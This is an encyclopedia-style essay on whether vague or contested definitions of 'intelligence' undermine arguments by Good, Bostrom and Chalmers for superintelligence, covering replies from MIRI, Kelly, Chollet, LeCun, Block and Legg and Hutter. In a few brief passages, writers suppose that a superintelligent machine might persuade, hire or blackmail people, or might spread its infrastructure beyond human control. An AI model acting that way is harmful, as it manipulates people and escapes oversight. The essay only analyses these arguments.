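# Definitional objections to arguments about superintelligence

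## The argument for superintelligence and the definitions it uses

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system, usually a machine, whose mental abilities far exceed those of humans. Since the 1960s, several mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that people may well build one, and that it would matter more than any earlier invention. Some critics object on engineering grounds. Others argue that "intelligence" has no agreed meaning, so "superintelligence" has none either, and an argument that relies on these terms cannot establish anything. This is a definitional objection, the claim that an argument fails because a central term is undefined, vague, ambiguous, empty or loaded.

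Defenders usually reply that the argument only requires machines that can do certain things, whatever the ability is called, so it needs no theory of intelligence. Some critics are unsatisfied with this reply because they think a list of such abilities assumes what the argument had to prove.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He began from the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as any machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

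Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, he argued, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science fiction author Vernor Vinge kept this condition when he quoted the passage in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

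In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out the middle step of Good's argument. In his reading, a machine that designs better than people do can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. People designed the machine, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The next machine can do the same, and so on, although critics see a gap in this inference. Because Good's definition covers *all* intellectual activities, he does not have to argue separately that his machine would be good at engineering.

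### Bostrom's definition

Later writers most often start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he "tentatively" defined a superintelligence as any system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". From here on, "superintelligence" has this meaning unless another author's definition is given.

Bostrom calls the definition noncommittal about how a superintelligence works and whether it would have conscious experience. His book considers computer programs, emulated brains, enhanced biological brains and networks of people as possible routes to one. He grants that consciousness might matter greatly for some questions, especially moral ones, but he is interested in what would bring about a superintelligence and what it would then cause.

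Bostrom's definition requires breadth. The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify because it is "smart" only within chess. Bostrom labels narrower kinds of superintelligence by field. An "engineering superintelligence", for example, would vastly outperform the best current human minds in engineering and perhaps in no other field.

Good's and Bostrom's definitions differ slightly. A machine that far surpassed every human at everything except writing poetry would fail Good's definition, which uses the word "all", but would probably meet Bostrom's, which uses "virtually all". Good also compares the machine with the cleverest person, while Bostrom's general definition refers only to "humans".

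### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers set out to put Good's reasoning into a form in which an opponent can see exactly which premise to deny. He uses three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

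1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. If AI exists, then absent defeaters AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, then absent defeaters AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers notes that the conclusion would be close to trivial if a defeater were defined as anything that prevents superintelligence.

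He calls the first premise the equivalence premise and offers two arguments for it. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will in time be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution, which has no foresight, has already produced human-level intelligence, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too.

The extension premise, which takes us from AI to AI+, depends on whether the method that produces the first AI is extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to produce systems that are more intelligent. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible in this sense. Emulating a brain more and more accurately isn't obviously extendible either. Chalmers thinks machine learning, artificial evolution and ordinary programming are probably extendible.

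The argument first uses Good's own reasoning in the amplification premise, which goes from AI+ to AI++. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. If each system AIₙ creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ, the series reaches AI++ after enough generations. This step requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

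Small steps need not add up to a large distance, so Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times. If each generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, it would take forty-nine generations to get there from the human level. But this calculation depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, as Chalmers concedes. Almost any measure on which the argument works can be rescaled so that the argument fails. For example, on a logarithmic scale where each tenfold gain adds one point, a hundredfold gain adds only two. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with people's intuitive sense of more and less intelligent.

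Chalmers acknowledges that the argument assumes that intelligence exists and that "it can be compared between systems". If either assumption fails, talk of AI+ and AI++ makes no sense. He accepts both assumptions for simplicity, and later restates the argument without the notion of intelligence. He also stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone. He argues that a system with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious or "truly" intelligent.

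### Four kinds of definition

People do different things when they define a word, and a complaint that is fair against one kind of definition can miss another entirely.

An author who gives a stipulative definition says how they will use a word, without claiming that anyone else uses it that way. A lease may define "the premises" as the flat and one parking space. A tenant who objects that parking spaces are not premises in ordinary English has misunderstood the document. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) illustrates this with "raimex", an invented word for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, so nobody can object that raimexes are really something else.

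A reportive definition is a claim about how people already use a word, and it can be wrong. Hitchcock's practical guide *Definition* gives the example of defining "house" as a single-family dwelling. A duplex is a house but holds two families, so the definition is too narrow.

An operational definition defines a term by a test for whether it applies. In Hitchcock's example, a cantaloupe is ripe if it smells sweet and musky, its seeds flop about when it is shaken, and its stem end gives a little when pressed. He also gives the example of IQ, where a person who scores *n* on a recognised test under standard conditions probably has an IQ of about *n*. He warns against treating the test as the whole meaning of the word. It is one way to find out whether the word applies, and there may be others, such as cutting the cantaloupe open.

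A functional definition identifies something by what it does. For example, a clock can be defined as a device for measuring time, whether it runs on a pendulum, a quartz crystal or falling water. Hitchcock cites this definition as too broad because it also covers watches, which people do not ordinarily call clocks. It therefore fails as a report of English usage, but it covers the right things for someone who only needs to know the time. People who discuss machines this way state functional requirements, which specify what a system must be able to do but not how it works inside or what to call the ability.

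These kinds of definition overlap. Bostrom's is stipulative, because he announces how he will use the term, and functional, because it concerns performance. Chalmers's labels are also stipulations, but he requires the measure to fit intuitive judgments, which ties them to what people ordinarily mean by "intelligent". To that extent, a critic can fault the labels for departing from ordinary usage, an objection that would not apply to an invented word like "raimex".

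### Validity, vagueness and equivocation

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. "All fish can fly; a trout is a fish; so a trout can fly" is valid. An argument is sound when it is valid and all its premises are true, so the trout argument is not sound, because most fish cannot fly. Chalmers's argument looks valid because it has the form "A; if A then B; if B then C; therefore C". Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or show that the argument only looks valid because a word changes meaning partway through.

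A word is vague when it has borderline cases. Skillful Reasoning's *Definitions and Conceptual Analysis* gives the example of "youth", which has no precise age at which it ends, though a writer who needs one can stipulate it. A vague word can still have clear cases. A child of twelve is young and a woman of ninety is not, wherever one draws the line.

Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion does not follow. An example is the argument that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. Each premise sounds true, but the conclusion is false, since crows have dark feathers. The argument fails because "light" means *not heavy* in the first premise and *pale* in the second, not because either sense has borderline cases. If "light" has the same sense in both premises, one of them is false.

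The word "singularity" is also ambiguous in the literature on superintelligence. Chalmers uses it for the intelligence explosion. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found writers using it for two very different scenarios. In one, machines become superintelligent and may threaten human existence. In the other, humans merge with their technology and become superintelligent themselves. Evidence for the second scenario is not evidence for the first, and Eden blames the ambiguity for "endless confusion". Bostrom avoids the word altogether for much the same reason.

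### Five definitional objections

Critics have long complained that nobody has defined the argument's terms. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and objected, in a piece on the website of IEET, an institute for technology ethics, that Chalmers had refused to say what AI, AI+ or AI++ meant. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the main points of disagreement in his debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker was whether any coherent concept of superintelligence exists. Aaronson gave a qualified yes but admitted that he could not state necessary and sufficient conditions for superintelligence.

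Behind such complaints lie at least five separate objections, and each would have to establish something different in order to defeat an argument.

1. The term is vague. Nobody can say exactly where human-level intelligence ends and something greater begins. A critic who relies on this has to show that the borderline cases matter to the argument, because a premise turns on them and so is neither clearly true nor clearly false, or because the machines it predicts would all fall in the unclear zone.

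2. The term shifts its meaning. This is the charge of equivocation, and it attacks validity. It requires two identifiable senses of "intelligence", with one premise that is plausible only in the first sense and another that is plausible only in the second. The critic must also show that no single sense makes all the premises plausible together.

3. The term names no single property. Perhaps "intelligence" is a loose label for memory, calculation, tact, planning and much else, which need not rise and fall together. For this to be fatal, the argument must need one property, so that it breaks down when someone puts particular abilities in its place.

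4. The property has no scale. Intelligence might be perfectly real and still not allow the comparisons that the argument makes. How much the critic has to show depends on the comparison. AI+ needs only an ordering, on which one system comes above another. AI++ needs more, since it sets the distance between a machine and a human against the distance between a human and a mouse. The critic must show that the missing comparison is one that the argument cannot do without.

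5. The definition is loaded. Hitchcock points out that people sometimes define a word in order to take a side, as when someone insists that marriage is by definition a union between a man and a woman. A definition of superintelligence might likewise have the disputed conclusion packed into it, or borrow the prestige of the word "intelligence" for something that has not earned it. Here the critic has to find a premise that owes its plausibility to the wording, and show that it loses that plausibility when someone restates it in neutral terms.

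## The case that undefined terms defeat the argument

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, called his first argument against Bostrom the "Argument From Wooly Definitions" in *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk he gave in Zagreb in October 2016. He begins by noting that "general intelligence" means different things in different places: human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, the ability to understand and model human behaviour, proficiency with language, or the capacity to make correct predictions. A system can easily have one of these abilities without the others, as a weather model does when it makes good predictions but cannot hold a conversation. Someone who hears that a machine will have general intelligence therefore doesn't know which of these abilities it will have.

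Cegłowski is especially suspicious of the idea that intelligence is like processor speed. A fast computer can emulate a slower one, however different they are inside, and he thinks believers in superintelligence expect a clever mind to emulate a less clever one in the same way. His counterexample is Stephen Hawking, who was far more intelligent than a cat but could not have persuaded one to get into a carrier.

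He also argues that people can define intelligence only by pointing to themselves, so nobody knows whether it is a quantity anyone could maximize. Human-level intelligence might be a trade-off. Despair might cripple any mind much smarter than ours, or such a mind might spend all its time in contemplation.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, answered Cegłowski in 2017 in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. MIRI read his argument as a charge of equivocation, in which "A implies B" and "B implies C" both seem obvious only because B means something different in each. It agreed that a lot of low-grade futurism makes this mistake but knew of no example in Bostrom. MIRI said that Bostrom's terms are vague because nobody has a good formal understanding of the concepts, and that vagueness is different from ambiguity.

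That distinction is correct, but it responds to an objection that Cegłowski barely made. He never identifies two premises in which the word has different meanings, as some later critics do. His list of five meanings is closer to a complaint that "intelligence" doesn't refer to a single property. MIRI has a better answer to that complaint. It argues that the debate hardly changes when people stop using the phrase "general intelligence", and tries to show this by making the case in other words.

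More working memory or faster thinking helps people with almost every demanding mental task. Whatever makes humans better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and drugs must have evolved to solve other problems, so the brain can't have a separate module for each of these tasks. Abilities this broad look useful for strategy and invention, and therefore for winning conflicts. Machines are easier to redesign and scale up than brains, and may do some of the redesigning themselves. Any of these claims could be false, but people can look for evidence about each without first agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

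MIRI responds to the cat example by arguing that people are easier to influence than cats, because they act on abstract ideas and anyone with an internet connection can persuade, hire or blackmail them. So a machine might succeed in influencing people without being able to emulate a human mind in Cegłowski's sense.

The trade-off is harder to dismiss. MIRI's point that more working memory helps almost everywhere counts against it, but this evidence comes from differences between people, and the pattern may not continue beyond the human range. Cegłowski hasn't shown that there is a trade-off either, and he introduces it with "for all we know". Earlier in the talk, while setting out Bostrom's premises, he says the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart. It is hard to see what "twice as smart" could mean if intelligence may not be a quantity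 at all.

### Many abilities and no single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He objects to graphs, including one in Bostrom's book, that place a small animal at the low end of a line and a genius at the high end, as if intelligence could be measured on a single scale like loudness. If there were such a line, scientists should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a horse along it, but they have no evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do. A sympathetic writer in The New Atlantis calls the mistake "false reification", the belief that intelligence is a bounded and unified thing.

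*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses an example from baseball to show that Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. Playing center field takes running, throwing, judging pitches, and hitting with accuracy and power. Every major league center fielder is better than the post's author at all of these, and so is better at the position, even though ability at it isn't one-dimensional.

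The general idea is dominance. Suppose two players have scores (x₁, …, xₙ) and (y₁, …, yₙ) for the same *n* skills. The first player dominates the second if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every skill and xᵢ > yᵢ for at least one. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide how much running counts relative to throwing. It leaves many pairs unranked, which is why Kelly's animals do not form a line, but it is meaningful for the pairs it ranks.

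A reader objected in the comments that people know which skills make up center fielding but have no such list for intelligence. The objection is fair if the list has to contain the basic components of thought. But Bostrom's definition refers to domains of interest, and people can list domains such as engineering, medicine and military strategy without a theory of the mind.

The argument doesn't require dominance. Humans don't dominate squirrels, because squirrels do better with acorns, yet people decide which forests the squirrels get to keep. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on a similar comparison in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree with the critics that intelligence isn't a scalar, meaning something that a single number can express. They also grant that greater intelligence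 may not always bring greater power, and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they reply that animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, and humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees. The example shows that a gap can have enormous consequences without any scale to measure it, though not that there is another such gap above us.

Kelly's objection seriously weakens any claim about how much more intelligent one system is than another. Dominance can rank one system above another, but it doesn't measure the gap between them. It therefore gives no meaning to a gain of 10 per cent per generation, or to the comparison in Chalmers's definition of AI++ between the machine's lead over humans and the human lead over mice. Anyone who accepts Kelly's objection has to drop those claims or find a measure for some particular ability.

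Apart from his objections to definitions, Kelly argues that engineers cannot optimize every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would. But this compares general machines with specialized ones, while the argument for superintelligence compares machines with people. A general system could lose to a dedicated chess program and still beat every human at chess. Kelly's example of physical strength is more relevant. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. If minds are like this too, there may never be a single superintelligent system in Bostrom's sense, though a collection of machines could still together outdo people at everything. Bostrom counts networks of people as a possible superintelligence,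 so he could hardly exclude networks of machines.

Kelly himself compares minds. His list of possible minds includes one that can create "a greater mind that can create a yet greater mind", so he must mean something by "greater".

### Whether any intelligence is general

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued in his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems. He inferred that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, so that an octopus is intelligent at being an octopus and a human at being human.

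Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) with an example about predicting coin flips. One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Another rule, due to Laplace, learns from experience. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it sets the probability of heads on the next flip at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

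Before any flips, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it gives 5/6. For the coin with the 0.73 bias, its estimate gets close to the right figure within a couple of hundred flips, and it can also estimate the bias of a coin that lands heads only 7 per cent of the time. A person is more general still. If the sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate for heads approaches 1/3, while a person notices the pattern and predicts every flip.

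The theorem applies to all of these predictors. If all possible sequences are equally likely, earlier flips give no information about later ones, and no method beats guessing. But the world has regularities, and some methods exploit a wider range of them than others, so generality in this sense comes in degrees. Yudkowsky says that humans have more of it than octopuses, and that this is why humans have walked on the Moon. The theorem does refute the idea of a machine that excels at every logically possible problem, but Good and Bostrom never needed one, because Good's definition covers the intellectual activities of people and Bostrom's covers domains of interest.

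Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who formerly led AI research at Meta, said on a podcast in December 2025 that the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use it to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialized. For example, he said, humans are terrible at chess because they lack the memory to search through many possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but he claimed that the brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess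 at all.

LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), denying that they had confused the two ideas. They argue that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that they feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. This is a sound reply to Hassabis's "in principle", which tells us little about what any actual brain or computer will do. But the fraction looks tiny partly because it is measured against a vast number of problems that nobody will ever care about, and Chollet's use of the theorem had the same weakness.

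Goldfeder and colleagues then test existing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with a broad range of human-like abilities. They say a useful definition must describe something feasible, be consistent with itself and allow people to measure progress. They fault OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", because testing it would take an ever-growing set of tasks. They reject several others because a definition based on human abilities cannot be called general. They admit that someone might call this mere semantics, but reply that semantics matter a great deal when researchers define a field's goal, because a false picture of generality could lead them to imitate humans when they should be aiming at something else.

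That is a reason to change what researchers aim at, but not to expect that machines will stay below the human level, and the paper's own proposal suggests the opposite. The authors want the field to pursue "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can adapt to exceed humans "at any task humans can do" and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They expect such systems to consist of specialized parts, and they measure them by how fast they learn new skills. They do not require one system to be the best at everything. But designing AI systems is a task that humans can do, so a system that met their definition could learn to do it better than people, which is the step on which Good built his argument.

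Their definition refers to tasks that have "utility", a central term that they say they have not precisely defined. They say the exact choice of definition is largely irrelevant to their arguments. Defenders of the argument for superintelligence say much the same about "intelligence".

LeCun's other remarks suggest that he understands the prediction well enough to disagree with it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports that when someone at a summit in India asked him whether superintelligence would arrive soon, he doubted it. He did not call the question meaningless. His denial of general intelligence is a claim about humans and about a label, so it leaves open whether machines will surpass people. He has argued separately that people would remain in charge if they did.

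### The brain and its surroundings

Chollet also objected that a brain is only one part of the system that produces intelligent behaviour, along with the body, the environment, other people and culture. Crivello quotes his summary, "Intelligence is situational", in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet believes the environment is currently the bottleneck, and gives the example of children who grow up without human company and can no longer acquire language when they return to it. A machine with a better "brain" might therefore gain much less than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

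Yudkowsky answers that he knows of no major writer on the subject who thinks minds solve problems independently of their surroundings. Children can always count on other people being there, so evolution had no reason to make them able to develop alone. Their failure to do so doesn't show that a designed mind would fail. He points to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that played Go against itself for three days and became far better than any human. Human masters learn from a long tradition of earlier games, which the program didn't need.

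Go is a favourable case for this reply, because a computer that knows the rules can generate all the experience it needs. In medicine, researchers have to run experiments, which take time. As Kelly says, nobody will find out how cells age by thinking about the existing literature. So Chollet's objection remains a serious challenge to the claim that superintelligence would follow "soon after" the first machines that surpass people, and agreeing on a definition would not weaken it.

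### Rival definitions of AGI

Definitions of AGI vary widely. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) sorts them by the choices behind them. Some definitions require economically valuable work. Others require a body, as in Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar American home and make coffee. Some researchers consider only results, while others require human-like processes. They also disagree about whether to compare a machine with one person or a whole society, whether intelligence includes judging which goals are worth having, and whether a definition has to be measurable.

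In their view, people won't settle these differences by thinking harder about the word. Intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it, so people with different values will disagree about which behaviour counts as intelligent.

Differing definitions make it risky to combine claims from different authors. A forecast that AGI will arrive by some date may be true if AGI means the ability to do office work and false if it includes making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. But other definitions need not defeat an argument if its author picks one and keeps to it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that Bostrom does not think superintelligence requires "general" intelligence; he requires only performance. The disputes also matter less the further a machine is above the human level. A system that greatly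 exceeded people in virtually all domains would satisfy most of the definitions based on results, even if it failed those that require consciousness or a body.

Vagueness is a bigger problem in a law than in a forecast. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. A company that wants to obey such a prohibition has to know which systems it covers, and it can't work that out from the word "superintelligence" alone. A critic could share all the signatories' fears and still object that regulators need a more exact term.

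### The forest fire

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody can define intelligence precisely, but they argue in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another part of their supplement, that this offers no protection. A forest fire burns people whether or not they understand its chemistry. People also made fire long before they understood combustion, so they might build intelligent machines without understanding intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" as a label for something that people have observed but do not yet understand well. As an example, they note that over thirty years humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none.

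The comparison with fire is a good answer to anyone who thinks a danger goes away when nobody can define it, but it can't show that the danger exists. A person in a forest fire sees the flames. People have seen the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and they have seen machines outplay everyone at chess, but they haven't yet seen a machine that greatly exceeds them in virtually all domains. Here Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that, if machines start covering the Earth with their infrastructure, the lack of a definition won't save anyone. They argue for that premise in other chapters, and the comparison with fire adds nothing to those arguments.

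Many eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things gave off, but no such substance existed. Using "intelligence" to mean whatever humans can do and chimpanzees can't is safe, but using it to mean a single thing inside the brain that engineers could build more of could repeat this mistake. The real explanation might involve many things, some of them outside the brain, as Chollet argues. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid most of this risk by using the word for capabilities and leaving open what produces them. They say that a machine that did world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists would have an enormous impact even if people denied that it was "truly intelligent".

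Aeon's *Why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder*, one of the more radical critiques, describes intelligence as "a shifting array masquerading as one thing", which exists only relative to human expectations. It also mentions that a virus almost stopped human travel worldwide in 2020. The virus wasn't intelligent by anyone's standard. If something unintelligent can have effects on that scale, a dispute about whether a machine is intelligent can't settle how much the machine will matter.

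### The burden of proof

A critic can ask for reasons to believe a premise without showing that it is false. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence is a free lunch* contrasts the risk from superintelligent AI with nuclear war, which has almost happened several times. The essay describes the AI risk as hypothetical and dependent on unproven assumptions, so the arguments for it would have to be "incredibly strong" to rank it among the top threats. It then offers Kelly's objections as sensible reasons for doubt.

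Most complaints about undefined terms can only show that a prediction is unsupported, not that it is wrong. When someone predicts that a machine will be "generally intelligent" and therefore powerful, a critic is entitled to ask which abilities they mean and how those abilities lead to power. Cegłowski's list of meanings and the variety of AGI definitions make that question reasonable. Until that question is answered, the critic has no reason to accept the prediction.

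A critic needs a claim about the world to refute a premise. Kelly makes one when he denies that all minds fall on a single scale, and it defeats any version of the argument that depends on such a scale. A trade-off that kept machines from surpassing people in many fields at once would defeat much more, including the step from AI to AI+ if the trade-off applied at the human level. But Cegłowski only suggests that such a trade-off is possible, and Kelly argues for it mainly by analogy with other machines. Chalmers's timetable would also fail if slow experiments held back every attempt to build better AI, but Chollet would have to show that this work depends on them.

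Defenders of arguments about superintelligence must do more than answer objections to their definitions. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten agrees that disputes over what intelligence is are a bad reason to doubt that AI could become more intelligent. But the commenter adds that the replies to those disputes show only that intelligence could increase over time, which falls well short of an intelligence explosion.

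## The case that capacities can replace the word intelligence

MIRI claimed that the case for taking superintelligence seriously doesn't depend on the term "general intelligence", but its paraphrase of that case barely covers the step in which each machine builds a better one. Chalmers had already addressed that step in his 2010 paper, in a section called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". He replaces intelligence with two abilities, G and H. G is an ability whose growth makes a system better at building systems that have it, and H is some ability that people care about. He derives an explosion in both from two premises about them.

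If the derivation works, a critic can't defeat the argument just by pointing out that "intelligence" means many things. They would have to argue that no real ability fits the description of G, or that the abilities people care about don't increase with G.

### Judging machines by what they do

Before he turns to G and H, Chalmers keeps the word "intelligence" and stipulates that it is a matter of behaviour alone. Behaviour here means physical outputs, such as text on a screen or the movements of a robot arm, along with what a system would do in situations that never come up. The stipulation lets him avoid a dispute about whether machines have minds. The philosopher John Searle, for example, imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding the language, and concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. If Searle is right, a machine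 could design drugs and computer chips without understanding anything. Chalmers thinks Searle is wrong, but he doesn't have to settle this here, because the drugs and chips would exist either way.

The philosopher Ned Block opposes this case more directly in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he attacks the idea that intelligence could consist only of behaviour. He starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. But people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words like "father" and returning stock questions, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. To strengthen his opponents' position, Block therefore drops the judge and defines conversational intelligence as the capacity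 to give a sensible series of replies to any series of remarks.

He then imagines a machine that meets this definition. A large team of programmers lists every hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so many of them in an hour. When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations on the list that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can do this for the whole hour, whatever the person types. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer thought of every clever thing it prints. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent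 depends partly on how the system produces it.

Nobody could build this machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He says the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligent" means.

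He also expected critics to say that he had just given the word "intelligence" a new meaning. He answers with the example of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. People take Jones for a genius until they find out how he does it, so the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances.

This is a good answer about the ordinary concept, but Chalmers has stipulated a different one. Block says that by "intelligence" he means something like the possession of thought or reason, not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Chalmers's argument is entirely about such comparisons, so someone could agree with Block that the machine has no thoughts and still accept every step from AI to AI++.

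Block's machine is also a poor model of a superintelligence, because its replies are limited by the abilities of the people who write them. A team could spend years on each reply, so the machine might converse better than any one person, but it couldn't print a chip design that nobody on the team could think of, except by an extremely unlikely accident.

Some writers want a behavioural definition that excludes the machine. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, argue that people should judge intelligence only from inputs and outputs, yet they hold that a lookup table can be perfectly skilled at a task and have no intelligence, because intelligence also requires learning. But the replies of Block's machine depend on the whole conversation so far, and its list includes conversations in which someone explains a new card game and the other party gradually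 gets better at it. A tester who had only the hour couldn't distinguish this from learning. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, defends the opposing view that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Chalmers's argument doesn't need to resolve this dispute, but his stipulation limits him to conclusions about outputs, which don't establish whether a superintelligence would be conscious or would deserve moral consideration.

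### Two definitions by performance

Judging intelligence by "behaviour alone" settles what counts as evidence of intelligence, but not which behaviour counts as more intelligent. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2005) proposed that intelligence is an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They based this on what experts' definitions of human intelligence had in common.

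Legg and Hutter's longer follow-up paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), explains why IQ is unsuitable for machines. IQ began as a ratio of mental age to actual age, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern scores give only a person's position in a population, on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15. On that curve, about one person in 76 billion would score 200 or higher. A score of 200 doesn't mean twice the ability of someone who scores 100, and its meaning would change if the population included machines that improved every year. Legg and Hutter therefore want an absolute measure that doesn't depend on who else takes the test, on particular senses or goals, or on whether the system is made of silicon or neurons.

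Legg and Hutter borrow their method from research on animals. Nobody can tell a rat what its task is, so experimenters reward it with food when it does the right thing, and Legg and Hutter likewise score machines by the rewards they obtain. They admit that this mixes the ability to solve a task with the ability to work out what the task is. They also joke that if the goal were to have as many offspring as possible, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. The joke reflects a real difficulty, because combining performance in many environments into a single score requires giving each environment a weight. Legg and Hutter call the weighting of different areas a fundamental problem. Changing the weights can reverse the order of two systems unless one does at least as well as the other in every environment.

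Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers on AI risk, defined intelligence as "optimization power divided by resources used". Optimization power is roughly the ability to bring about outcomes that rank high among a system's goals and would be very unlikely to happen by chance. By this definition, if two chess programs play equally well and one needs a thousandth of the computing time, that one is more intelligent. Block's machine scores almost nothing, since its list wouldn't fit in the universe. Block discusses a similar proposal, which requires a system to reply sensibly without explosive growth in the computing it needs. He points out that accepting this requirement concedes his main claim, because it makes intelligence depend partly on how the system works inside.

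A defender of the argument for superintelligence can accept that concession, but dividing optimization power by resources causes a different problem. A small program that uses few resources might score higher than a vast data centre that can do far more. Someone interested in how machines will affect the world cares mainly about optimization power, and about resources only because they limit how many such machines there can be.

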